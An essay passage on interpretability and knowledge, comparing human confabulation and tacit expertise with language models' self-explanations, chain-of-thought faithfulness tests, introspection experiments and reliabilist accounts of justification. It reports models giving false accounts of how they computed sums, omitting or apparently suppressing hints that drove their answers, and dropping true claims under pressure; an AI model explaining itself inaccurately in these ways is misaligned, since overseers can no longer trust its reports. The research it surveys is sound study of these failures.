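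The word combined sensibly with "extremely" and "not", as the proposal requires. But the researchers had defined the concept themselves, so they didn't discover one that people lacked. Hewitt and colleagues also admit that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it. Someone could use the new word successfully for years and still be unable to say what it means.

One could also ask the model for a definition. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes training a new word that made Gemma answer in a single sentence. When asked for synonyms of the word, Gemma offered "lack", among others. The paper calls such a word a machine-only synonym because it affects the model's behavior although people wouldn't see the connection. So when a method translates activations into English, a familiar word in the translation may not have its familiar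 meaning.

### Representations that nobody may be able to interpret

Paul Humphreys defined opacity in terms of the steps of a process, and later described another kind, representational opacity, which concerns what a model represents. In his account, as summarised in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026), a deep network spreads its representations over many units, so a scientist has to infer what it represents, and often nobody knows how. With Ramón Alvarado, Humphreys also suggested that some of these representations have features that "do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts", and he asked whether some might be permanently unknowable.

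The evidence so far doesn't show that anything a network has learned is impossible to state in human terms. Lemos and colleagues recovered a law of physics from a network, and grandmasters apparently learned something from AlphaZero that nobody had managed to put into words. The features in adversarial examples are better candidates for knowledge that can't be stated, since people can't see them even when they know where to look. But failing to find a human description is weak evidence that none exists, especially when researchers have been looking for only a few years.

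Ratti argues that Humphreys overstates how much this opacity matters to science, because its importance depends on what scientists are trying to do. In cancer genomics, some biologists want to explain a cancer's mechanism by identifying the parts involved and how they affect one another. A large network that predicts well is of little use for this, because they can't match its components to genes and processes in the cell. Others want to sort tumours into types, and they can check the network's classification against clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing how it represents a tumour. Ratti also warns that having such networks available can draw a field away from explanation and towards prediction. Biologists might then be able to tell two types of tumour apart reliably without knowing how they differ.

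## Do people explain their own knowledge better than models do?

Doctors, musicians and chess players know things that they struggle to put into words, and a biologist might reliably tell two types of tumour apart without knowing how they differ. Yet people who complain that nobody can say what a network knows are usually contrasting networks with humans, because we expect a person to be able to say what they know and why they believe it. Philosophers have described what that ability involves, and psychologists have tested how far people have it.

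### What a person takes on by claiming to know something

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars argued that calling someone's state knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than describing it as we would describe their temperature. For Sellars, even a simple report such as "this is green" expresses knowledge only if the speaker also knows that their reports of this kind are reliable.

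Robert Brandom developed the idea in *Making It Explicit* (1994) and *Articulating Reasons* (2000). He imagines a parrot that someone has trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as any person, but it has no idea that red things are coloured or that a red thing isn't green, so it isn't claiming anything. A doctor who tells a colleague that a lesion is malignant does several things at once, in Brandom's account:

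- She commits herself to a particular proposition and to what follows from it, for instance that the lesion isn't harmless.
- She takes on a duty to give reasons if someone has grounds for doubting her.
- She entitles her colleague to repeat the claim and to refer anyone who challenges it back to her.

If the colleague then says that she *knows* the lesion is malignant, he attributes the commitment to her, accepts that she is entitled to it, and makes the same commitment himself. These steps correspond to belief, justification and truth in the traditional definition of knowledge.

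Unlike the parrot, a current language model can draw consequences from what it has said and offer reasons at length. But Sellars and Brandom mean reasons that support a claim, whereas someone trying to interpret a model wants to know what produced the output. These can differ in people too. Someone may have excellent evidence that a friend is innocent and yet believe it purely out of loyalty.

### Knowing more than one can tell

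Sometimes people can't give any reasons for what they know. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". We can pick out a friend's face among a thousand others, but we usually can't say how. Polanyi's explanation is that we attend to the whole face and rely on its features without attending to them. Similarly, a pianist relies on her finger movements and may have to stop playing if she starts to watch them.

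His example in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the curve has to be tight enough to keep the bicycle up. In symbols,

1/r = g tan θ / v²

where r is the radius of the curve, θ the angle of lean, v the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed, the same lean requires only a quarter of the curvature. Cyclists roughly follow this rule, almost none of them know it, and learning it doesn't help anyone to ride.

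Ryle argued that skill does not reduce to knowing facts. Polanyi went further, arguing that all knowledge, including a physicist's grasp of an equation, has a tacit part, because people always rely on more than they are attending to. If he is right, nobody could meet a standard that required them to state everything their knowledge depends on.

Chick sexing is the best-known example of expert perception. Hatcheries want to separate male and female chicks on the day they hatch, when the two look almost the same. According to a 1987 study by Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar, experts can sort a thousand chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for less than half a second. Sexers traditionally learned through years of practice, and philosophers often cite them as people who know the answer without knowing how they know it.

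Biederman and Shiffrar showed people who had never sexed chicks 18 photographs of the relevant part of the bird, including rare and difficult examples. They got about 60% right, only a little better than guessing. The researchers then told them where to find one small structure and how to tell the sexes apart by whether it was rounded or flat. On a second attempt they got 84% right, about the same as professionals shown the same pictures. Their mistakes also became much more like the professionals'.

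So part of the chick sexers' knowledge could be put into words once somebody looked for the right ones, although a photograph leaves out the handling of a live chick. This is a reason for caution about tacit knowledge in general, including in neural networks, because someone else may be able to state what its holder can't.

### Reasons that were not the reasons

Confident but wrong explanations are more troubling. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes experiments in which people misreported what had influenced them. In one, the researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. The further to the right a pair was, the more people chose it, with 12% choosing the leftmost and 40% the rightmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied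 that it could have had an effect when asked.

In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", which were meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across several such questions, memorising related pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. The students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs when explaining why they had said "Tide". They said that it was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When the researchers asked about the words directly, about a third agreed that the words had probably had an effect.

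Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in these situations don't observe the causes of their judgements but infer them, using ordinary ideas about what makes people like things. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this directly. Participants read about a job applicant, judged her in several respects, and then said how much various facts about her had influenced them. Other people, who had not read the file, guessed how much such facts would influence someone. The participants' reports closely matched these guesses, but neither matched the real effects, except for judgements of intelligence. The participants seemed to have no information about their own judgements that a stranger lacked.

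In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported another failure, which they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had not chosen. People noticed at the time in 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% even counting every later sign of suspicion. In the rest, people explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by naming a feature that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

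The effect extends beyond taste to moral views. In a 2012 study, Hall and colleagues had people rate moral claims on a trick questionnaire, which then reversed the wording of two of the claims. Of 160 participants, 69% accepted at least one of the altered statements as their own view, and many argued for the opposite of their original position.

This evidence doesn't show that people never know their own reasons. A person who multiplies 17 by 24 on paper can normally say how they did it. Ben Newell and David Shanks have argued that the stocking shoppers may have been right to deny that position mattered. If shoppers looked at the pairs from left to right and preferred the latest one as long as it was no worse, position influenced the result even though they never considered it. Most of these experiments also involve choices between nearly equal options, so people had no strong reasons to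 report. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report quite accurately what they are attending to while they work through a problem, but are less accurate when someone asks them to explain it afterwards.

### How a model added 36 and 59

A sum is therefore a fair place to begin with models. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. They replaced parts of the model with more readable components, traced which features contributed to the answer, and tested such tracings by changing features in the original model. They found two paths running at the same time:

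1. **A rough path.** One feature responds to adding a number somewhere near 57. It feeds another for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which in turn feeds a feature for sums near 92.
2. **An exact path for the last digit.** Features for numbers that end in 6 and 9 feed a kind of memorised table, which gives a sum that ends in 5.

The last digit alone would allow 85, 95 or 105, and the rough path alone would allow any number in the low nineties or so, but together they give 95.

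The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the tracing showed the same two paths and no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training on text that contains correct sums produced the two paths, while training on people's explanations of sums taught it what such explanations look like.

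The tracing is incomplete, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. But if it is right about this sum, the model's account of itself is false in the same way as the accounts Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave. The model gives a plausible description of how someone would do the sum, which a stranger could have given equally well.

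Children sometimes misreport their arithmetic too. In 1998, Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave eight-year-olds problems such as 18 + 24 − 24, which need no calculation. Most of the children went through a stage when they answered too quickly to have done the sum but still said they had added and subtracted. With a little more practice, they could describe the shortcut. Haiku didn't come to describe its own method during the conversation, and it isn't clear what would lead a model to do so.

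### Does the written reasoning mention what mattered?

Haiku gave its explanation after the answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the text is more like Ericsson and Simon's reports from people still working on a problem. This text, called a chain of thought, can also be part of how the model reaches its answer, because the model takes what it has written so far as input. An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that produced the output. Researchers have found a fairly simple way to catch some unfaithful explanations.

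They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning says so:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that when models used a hint in the prompt to reach an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it for brevity.

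Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with openly available weights, using 498 questions. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with a range from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Larger models were not noticeably more faithful than smaller ones. The type of hint mattered a great deal, and so did the way of judging:

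| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to a keyword search with other models as judges |
|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
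| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search and Sonnet disagree most on the hint that cites a professor's belief. The keyword search counts any mention that the professor believes something, while Sonnet had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model could mention the professor, then give an independent argument for the wrong answer, and pass the first test but not the second. Any single faithfulness rate therefore depends on how faithfulness is defined. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found, and Young thinks this is partly because his hints were more explicit.

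The final answers that users see may be even less faithful than the reasoning. In a rougher analysis based on keywords, models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only about 28.6% of the time. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. Young thinks that models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it. A more mundane explanation is that models learn to write short final answers that argue for a conclusion, just as a person's report on a decision rarely mentions the casual conversation that prompted it.

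Planted hints are artificial, but the problem also appears without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases where a model gives the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it with different reasoning each time. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

None of the shoppers mentioned the position of the stockings, but comparing them with these percentages isn't a fair test of whether models explain themselves better than people. A sentence about a Stanford professor is in plain view, and most people who changed their answer because of it could surely say so if they wanted to. Nobody has yet given people and models the same hints and questions on a large scale. The more limited similarity is that both people and models can give a fluent, reasonable explanation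 that leaves out what made the difference.

### Can a model report its own states?

A true explanation of oneself could still be a lucky guess. Nisbett and Bellows tested for this by checking whether outsiders could guess as well as the participants, and researchers have independently developed much the same test for models. If a model has privileged access to its own states, it should be able to report things about them that an observer with the same outside evidence can't.

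*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence for privileged access in models is mixed. In one study it describes, researchers trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and the results suggest that the model used information not available from its behaviour alone. In another, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and their judgements fitted their own probabilities for the sentences no better than they fitted other models' probabilities.

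In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) found the pattern of activation that corresponds to a known concept, added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, noticed the thought and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable conditions.

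In a second experiment, which can be compared with choice blindness, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into a model's answer and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. Some models tended to say the word was an accident. When he also added the matching concept to the activations from before the answer, they were more likely to say they had intended it. These models were evidently checking the word against some record of what they had been about to say, which Johansson's participants failed to do with the faces. But an out-of-place word is much easier to notice than a swapped photograph of a similar face.

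In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that such experiments show introspection. They re-examined one experiment in which models had to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' hidden states. Classifiers that saw only the input text did as well as the models, so the task didn't require access to those states. They also examined a task in which models had to detect tampering with their activations. The models couldn't reliably distinguish tampering from odd changes to the text, so they may have been detecting only that something was unusual.

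A later paper, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), tries to meet objections of this kind by listing what a genuine report would need:

- *Accuracy*: the report describes the state correctly.
- *Grounding*: if the state had been different, the report would have been too.
- *Internality*: the model doesn't find out by reading its own earlier output.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the report comes from a representation of the state, and isn't just the state spilling over into words.

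The experimenters changed hidden activations but not the visible text, so the model couldn't have read the answer from the text. They argue that the model therefore processes information about the change before it answers. This is decent evidence of grounding and internality. It doesn't fully answer Singh and colleagues, since a model could have an internal signal that responds to both tampering and strange text. A person with a headache knows that it is a headache, but doesn't necessarily know whether dehydration or bad news caused it either.

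Part of the disagreement is over what counts as introspection. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) notes that some researchers require privileged access, while others require explicit reasoning about activations. It proposes to count any accurate belief about one's own behaviour that is useful for making decisions. By that standard, someone who has learned from experience that they are rude when hungry is introspecting, even though their family could learn the same thing by watching them. Much of what people know about themselves is probably of this kind. People still seem to have an advantage in reporting current experiences and deliberate thoughts, and the evidence that models can do something similar is patchy and less than two years old.

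### Is it a double standard?

A House of Lords committee said in 2018 that it was unacceptable to use an AI system that substantially affects someone's life unless the system could fully and satisfactorily explain its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, replied that nobody asks this of people. A loan officer can say that an applicant seemed unreliable, when the cause may have been the applicant's unshaven face. Nobody expects the officer to describe what happened in their brain. A judge may decide what is fair and then look for a precedent to support it.

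The reasons people give belong to what Dennett called the intentional stance, which explains behaviour by beliefs and desires. Dennett contrasts it with the design stance, which explains how a thing's parts work together, and the physical stance, which uses physics and chemistry. "Mary stayed in because she is saving for a house" is a good intentional explanation, even though it doesn't mention neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think this kind of explanation should normally be enough for machines too. For example, a car insurer's program could report that a driver's many night trips raised the premium, or that fewer would have lowered it.

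Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that we still want more explanation from machines than from people because we mistakenly believe we understand how other people make decisions (reported by Emma Young, 2022, for the British Psychological Society).

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, splits the argument into two claims. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers. The second is that, if they are, it is a mistake to want them to be more transparent. Hill rejects the second claim, and it does look weak. If a court's human and automated decisions are equally obscure, one could reasonably want to make both more transparent, or to start with whichever is easier.

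Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh think that software should often have to meet a higher standard of explanation than people. In a 2022 reply to Zerilli and colleagues, they discuss the Boeing 737 Max that crashed as Lion Air Flight 610, killing 189 people. Its stability software relied heavily on one sensor, which had failed. An intentional explanation, that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down, would be accurate but would leave out the design fault that investigators needed to find. People can inspect and change the design of software in ways they can't with a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh infer that people are more responsible for how software works and should hold it to the higher standard, unless the drawbacks are too great.

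They also argue that some networks have no intentional explanation. Suppose an image classifier relies on a quantity like

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

where each x is the colour of one pixel. There may be no belief about dogs that corresponds to this, so nobody could truthfully say what the classifier "thought". A simpler model might approximate it in familiar terms, but then nobody would know whether the approximation was faithful.

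The psychological evidence supports much of what Zerilli and colleagues say about people. Confident explanations can be wrong, and the people who give them can't tell. But the same evidence undermines their remedy, because an intentional explanation from a model may be no more accurate than a shopper's explanation for choosing a pair of stockings. It hardly matters if a model's explanation wrongly includes carrying the 1, but it matters a good deal if a doctor reads that a lesion's irregular border settled the diagnosis when the ruler beside it did. Zerilli takes a more moderate position in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, arguing that intentional explanations will often be sufficient if they track the system's behavior, but that some situations require deeper ones.

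Günther and Kasirzadeh's first argument works best for software that people designed, such as Boeing's. But nobody designed the two paths that Haiku uses to add numbers, and finding them took a specialised method that usually fails. Günther and Kasirzadeh's second argument also weakens their first, because a network with no intentional explanation is one whose design explains little about its outputs. For example, the number of layers in a network doesn't explain why it classified an image as a dog.

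Even so, researchers can test models in ways that they can't test people. They can ask a model the same question with and without a professor's opinion and know that the first attempt won't affect the second. They can also change a single activation and observe the effect, and they can't do either with a judge. It is therefore reasonable to hold models to a higher standard where such tests are feasible and the decision matters, because people can find out more about models, not because human decisions are already transparent.

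Another reply to Zerilli and colleagues is that giving reasons changes people. Someone who says she hired a candidate for his experience has given herself and others a standard, and she is likely to look for experience next time. This can happen even when the reason was false. In a later choice-blindness experiment, people who had been tricked into thinking they had chosen a face tended to prefer that face when they chose again. When current systems generate an explanation after a decision, it usually doesn't affect the model's next decision. Such an effect is possible, though, since a model that the Jacobian lens researchers trained to state ethical principles also behaved better.

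### Who answers for the claim?

Besides offering reasons, Brandom's doctor let her colleague pass on her claim and refer any challenge back to her. In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen (2023) argues that science depends on this arrangement and that opaque AI systems interfere with it.

A modern research team may include a statistician, a geneticist and a clinician, none of whom could check the others' work. John Hardwig argued in the 1980s that in such cases part of each researcher's justification is trust in colleagues. Philosophers commonly distinguish this trust from reliance. If a shelf we rely on collapses, we may be disappointed but we haven't been betrayed, as we would be by a colleague who invented data. On this view, trust makes sense only towards someone who can take responsibility for what they do.

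Koskinen says that researchers' own thinking is not fully transparent to them, and that nobody is aware of all the assumptions behind their work. Scientists deal with this by documenting what they did, training newcomers and reviewing each other's papers, so that others can find mistakes the author couldn't. This is a better model of human knowledge than the one the double-standard dispute often assumes. People's explanations of themselves are unreliable, but a scientific claim rests on the author's continuing obligation to produce the data, respond to criticism and withdraw the claim if it fails, as well as on their account of how they came to believe it.

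Instruments fit this account as long as someone trustworthy understands how they work and takes responsibility for them. A biologist who knows little optics can use a microscope because other people understand how it works. If she uses a neural network to classify tumours, she can't follow its workings, just as she can't follow the geneticist's work she relies on. But the geneticist understands that work, while there may be nobody who understands how the network reaches its results.

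Koskinen considers three ways to close the gap and finds that none of them fits the usual account of trust in science:

- Philosophers could adopt a weaker notion of trust that applies to machines. This gives up the idea that trust can be betrayed, which was the reason for distinguishing it from reliance.
- They could accept that AI systems act as something like members of the team, but members whom nobody can hold responsible.
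- They could treat the scientist and the system as a single extended agent, with the scientist responsible for the whole. She would then have to answer for a part that she can't understand.

Being answerable for a claim includes standing by it when the challenge is a bad one. A language model can apologise and offer new reasons, but the models that Sokol and colleagues tested abandoned the claim that the Earth is round under pressure that included no evidence. A model also has no career or reputation to lose. The company that made it does have a reputation to lose, and could accept responsibility for errors as a manufacturer does for a faulty scanner. An injured patient could then sue the company, but the biologist would still have no one who can tell her why the network put a particular tumour in the wrong class, or whether it will do so again.

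## Can an output be knowledge if nobody can say why it is right?

Suppose a neural network classifies a tumour correctly, and the biologist using it believes the result. We can ask whether the network knows what kind of tumour it is, which depends on whether networks have beliefs. We can also ask whether the biologist knows. That question doesn't depend on whether machines have minds, because the belief is hers. Most philosophers who write about opaque models concentrate on people like her.

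In *Computational Beliefs*, Grindrod uses the term "computational beliefs" for beliefs that people form from the output of a machine learning algorithm, and argues that such beliefs can be both justified and true. The biologist's belief in this example is true, so the dispute is about whether she is justified in believing the output when nobody can say how the network reached it.

### Seeing how the result came about

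One answer is that nothing does until someone opens up the network. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, sets out this view before arguing against it. On his formulation, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output just in case

1. someone shows, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached the output, and
2. the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm really took that path.

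Durán gives two examples. In 2020, researchers used the BenevolentAI system to search biomedical data for existing drugs that might treat Covid-19, and it picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. The system organises its data as a graph of relations between diseases, genes and drugs. The graph shows that baricitinib blocks a protein associated with the virus's entry into cells and two proteins involved in signalling, whereas some rival drugs block only the entry protein. The second example is LIME, a program that approximates a classifier's behaviour around a single case with a simpler model. If a classifier predicts that a patient has flu, LIME's output might show that "sneeze" and "headache" counted for the prediction and "no fatigue" counted against it.

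The graph contains claims about biology, which a biologist can check and defend without mentioning the system. LIME's list shows only which inputs moved the output, so a doctor must already know that sneezing is a sign of flu. The list is still useful because a doctor could notice an input that looks wrong, such as the name of the clinic. But LIME's simpler model is an approximation, so the second condition may fail even when the list looks sensible.

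The view is also very demanding. If the path means every step of the calculation, nobody is justified in believing anything a large network produces, including that Paris is the capital of France. If a partial account is enough, defenders of transparency need to say how much is enough and why.

### Reliability without an explanation

Durán and Formanek point out that mathematicians can establish truths about all natural numbers, which nobody could check one by one, because they have grounds for trusting methods such as induction. They think that people can trust a computation in a similar way without following its steps. Their theory, computational reliabilism, applies Alvin Goldman's view of justification to computations. Goldman holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs.

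*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) illustrates reliabilism with an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. A novice and an expert bird-watcher see the same bird, and both believe it is a pink-spotted flycatcher. Both are right, but only the expert is justified, because the novice is guessing. The expert can't describe the mental processes she used to identify the bird and may say only that she is an expert. A network trained on enough pictures of birds would be in much the same position as the expert. Smart and colleagues think people who rely on machine learning have mostly adopted reliabilism without saying so.

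Since nobody can establish reliability by following the computation, reliabilists need other signs of it. Durán and Formanek listed four in 2018: methods for verifying and validating the system, analysis of its robustness, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Durán has since extended the theory to machine learning, and he now groups what he calls reliability indicators into three types:

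- **Technical performance.** This covers error rates, the handling of data, and tests on data unlike the training data. For example, researchers can compare a program's forecast of how a disease will progress with the records of earlier patients.
- **Scientific practice.** This concerns how well the system incorporates accepted concepts, theories and causal knowledge, and whether people with the relevant expertise helped to build it.
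- **Social assessment.** Other researchers try to replicate the results, argue about them, and check whether they fit what is already known.

Indicators can also count against a system's reliability. Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Anyone checking its reliability would have found that its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no independent safety mechanism to stop the beam.

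No single indicator guarantees reliability, and Durán doesn't say how to weigh the indicators when they conflict. He also deliberately leaves out the inner workings of the algorithm. A reliabilist can still use interpretability as evidence of reliability. If someone discovers that a lesion classifier responds to rulers, they have reason to expect errors in clinics that don't use rulers. For a strict reliabilist, the discovery matters only because it helps predict such errors.

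### Convictions and faces

Durán's main example is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used over 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network's AUROC, a ranking score also used for truth probes, was 0.954. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%. This suggests that the original network had found some pattern in the photographs and had not just memorised them.

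Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network was not connected to any accepted body of knowledge about them. The network did well on the first type of indicator but failed badly on the second.

The conclusion is surely right, but the case is awkward for reliabilism. The network may have been fairly reliable about whether a photograph belongs with the photographs of convicted or wanted people in this collection. It doesn't follow that it was reliable about whether someone is a criminal. A reliabilist has to say which proposition the output stands for before anyone can measure its reliability.

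Durán also presents the case as a failure of transparency, because Wu and Zhang defended the outputs by appealing to the functions that computed them. But an AUROC measures outputs, and a high score on test photographs is the evidence a simple reliabilist would cite. Looking inside the network might have helped by showing which features of the faces or the photographs it was using. Durán concedes in a note that a defender of explanations could make this point.

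### "Door, 100%"

*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026, in *Minds and Machines*) objects that computational reliabilism attributes reliability to the wrong thing, because a computation doesn't produce a belief until a person has interpreted its result. The paper's example is a robot that lets emergency services explore dangerous places, such as a suspected bomb laboratory, from a distance. If the robot's screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may conclude that there is certainly a door ahead, while someone who helped build the system will be more cautious. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another.

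The robot also maps radiation. Its designers built the map for radiation from solid objects, and gamma rays can hide alpha and beta rays on it. A police officer who doesn't know this could form dangerous false beliefs even when the map is working as intended.

Schmidt and Blatt's second objection is that the theory doesn't specify how often a reliable process must be right. They think this depends on the stakes, and they borrow a well-known example. On Friday, you decide to pay in a cheque tomorrow instead of queuing today, because you remember that your bank is open on Saturdays. If a delay would cost you a small fine, we would probably say that you know the bank will be open, but if a delay would be disastrous, we might say that you don't know until you have checked. Some philosophers hold instead that the stakes affect only what you should do, not what you know. On either view, a hospital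 would have to demand greater reliability from a diagnostic program than from one that sorts holiday photographs.

Goldman's original theory doesn't require believers to know that their process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek, like Schmidt and Blatt, want people to be able to give reasons for thinking it is reliable. Under this requirement, the biologist doesn't need to explain why this output is right, but she or someone she can rely on should be able to explain why the system is usually right.

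Most users can't do that themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it for them. A certifier would need what they call a construction model, which lists the system's main elements, how they interact, what problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. The certifier would also check that users understand the system's limits. This approach still requires some transparency, though a construction model gives far less detail than a full account of the computation. Certifiers could also use something like clinical trials. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

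### Right 98 times in 100

Even a very high success rate can mean little. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, points out that if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that rarely detects it will nearly always be right. The extreme case is a model that says "healthy" every time. Suppose 1,000 patients include 20 who are ill, and compare it with a model that detects 90% of the ill patients and clears 95% of the healthy ones:

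| | Always says "healthy" | Responds to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients detected, out of 20 | 0 | 18 |
| Healthy patients cleared, out of 980 | 980 | 931 |
| Correct outputs overall | 98.0% | 94.9% |
| Share of "healthy" outputs that are right | 98.0% | 99.8% |

The first model is right more often, but its output carries no information. In symbols,

P(healthy | output "healthy") = P(healthy) = 0.98

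so a doctor who hears the output should be exactly as confident as before.

A reliabilist can reply that overall accuracy is a poor measure and that testers should count missed cases and false alarms separately, as Schmidt and Blatt recommend. This good advice would stop any hospital from buying the first model, but it doesn't fully answer the philosophical question. If a healthy patient believes the first model's result, her belief is true and comes from a process that is right 98% of the time. Her belief is justified by the usual definition of reliability, yet it seems odd to say that she learned from the model that she is healthy.

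Vandenburgh compares such beliefs with a legal example. A bus has caused a crash, and the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. The company is probably responsible, but nobody knows that it is, and a court should not hold it liable on this evidence alone. The court should look for evidence connected with the crash itself, such as an eyewitness account. He argues that trusting an algorithm likewise requires knowledge, because only knowledge entitles people to stop inquiring and act.

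Vandenburgh's requirement is too strong for many uses of a model. When the second model in the table flags a patient, the chance that the patient is ill is only 18 in 67, or about 27%. The doctor doesn't know that the patient is ill, but it is sensible to order a further test. The requirement is more plausible for someone who intends to accept the output without checking further.

### Space above the shoulders

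What would the patient need in order to know? Vandenburgh uses a condition that epistemologists call safety, which requires that a belief could not easily have been false. If someone reads 8:14 from a clock that stopped yesterday, and it happens to be 8:14, the belief is true but unsafe, because a minute later they would have believed the same thing and been wrong. More formally, let d measure how much one possible situation differs from another. An output in the actual situation w is safe if it is true in every situation w′ where

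d(w, w′) < ε and the model gives the same output

for some small distance ε. The model that always says "healthy" fails this test for any healthy patient who could easily have caught the disease.

The distance between two situations can't simply be the difference between their images. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, nearly every pixel of the X-ray might be different, but the situation would be almost the same. A hacker could also replace a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's. The images would then be identical, even though a great deal would have to happen to get from one situation to the other.

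Vandenburgh's main example follows a 2021 study by Alex DeGrave and colleagues of models that detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The images of uninfected patients came from one public collection, and those of infected patients from another. A model trained on them did extremely well on test images from the same two collections. But it had partly learned to tell the collections apart, for example by the amount of space above the patient's shoulders, and it did worse on images from elsewhere. A feature that correlates with the right answer in the data but has no causal connection to it is called a shortcut.

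An invented example shows how much a shortcut can distort a test. Suppose 90% of the infected patients' images and 10% of the others have extra space above the shoulders. A rule based only on this space will be right 90% of the time on images from those collections. In a hospital where every image has the extra space, the same rule will diagnose everyone with Covid-19. If 5% of the patients have it, the rule will be right 5% of the time.

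In the real study, interpretability methods highlighted parts of the image outside the lungs. This is suspicious, but not conclusive, since a model may respond to an irrelevant feature without ever being misled by it. Vandenburgh gives a simple example. A model has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and has to report x. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and reports 1 whenever z is above 0.5. An explanation of its output could fairly mention y, but z is 0 when x is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when x is 1, so the model is always right.

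DeGrave and colleagues therefore used the highlighted regions to create images that combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from infected patients, and the model did worse on them. Interpretability was most useful here for finding out what to test. The ordinary test could not have revealed the problem, because its images had the same shortcut as the training images.

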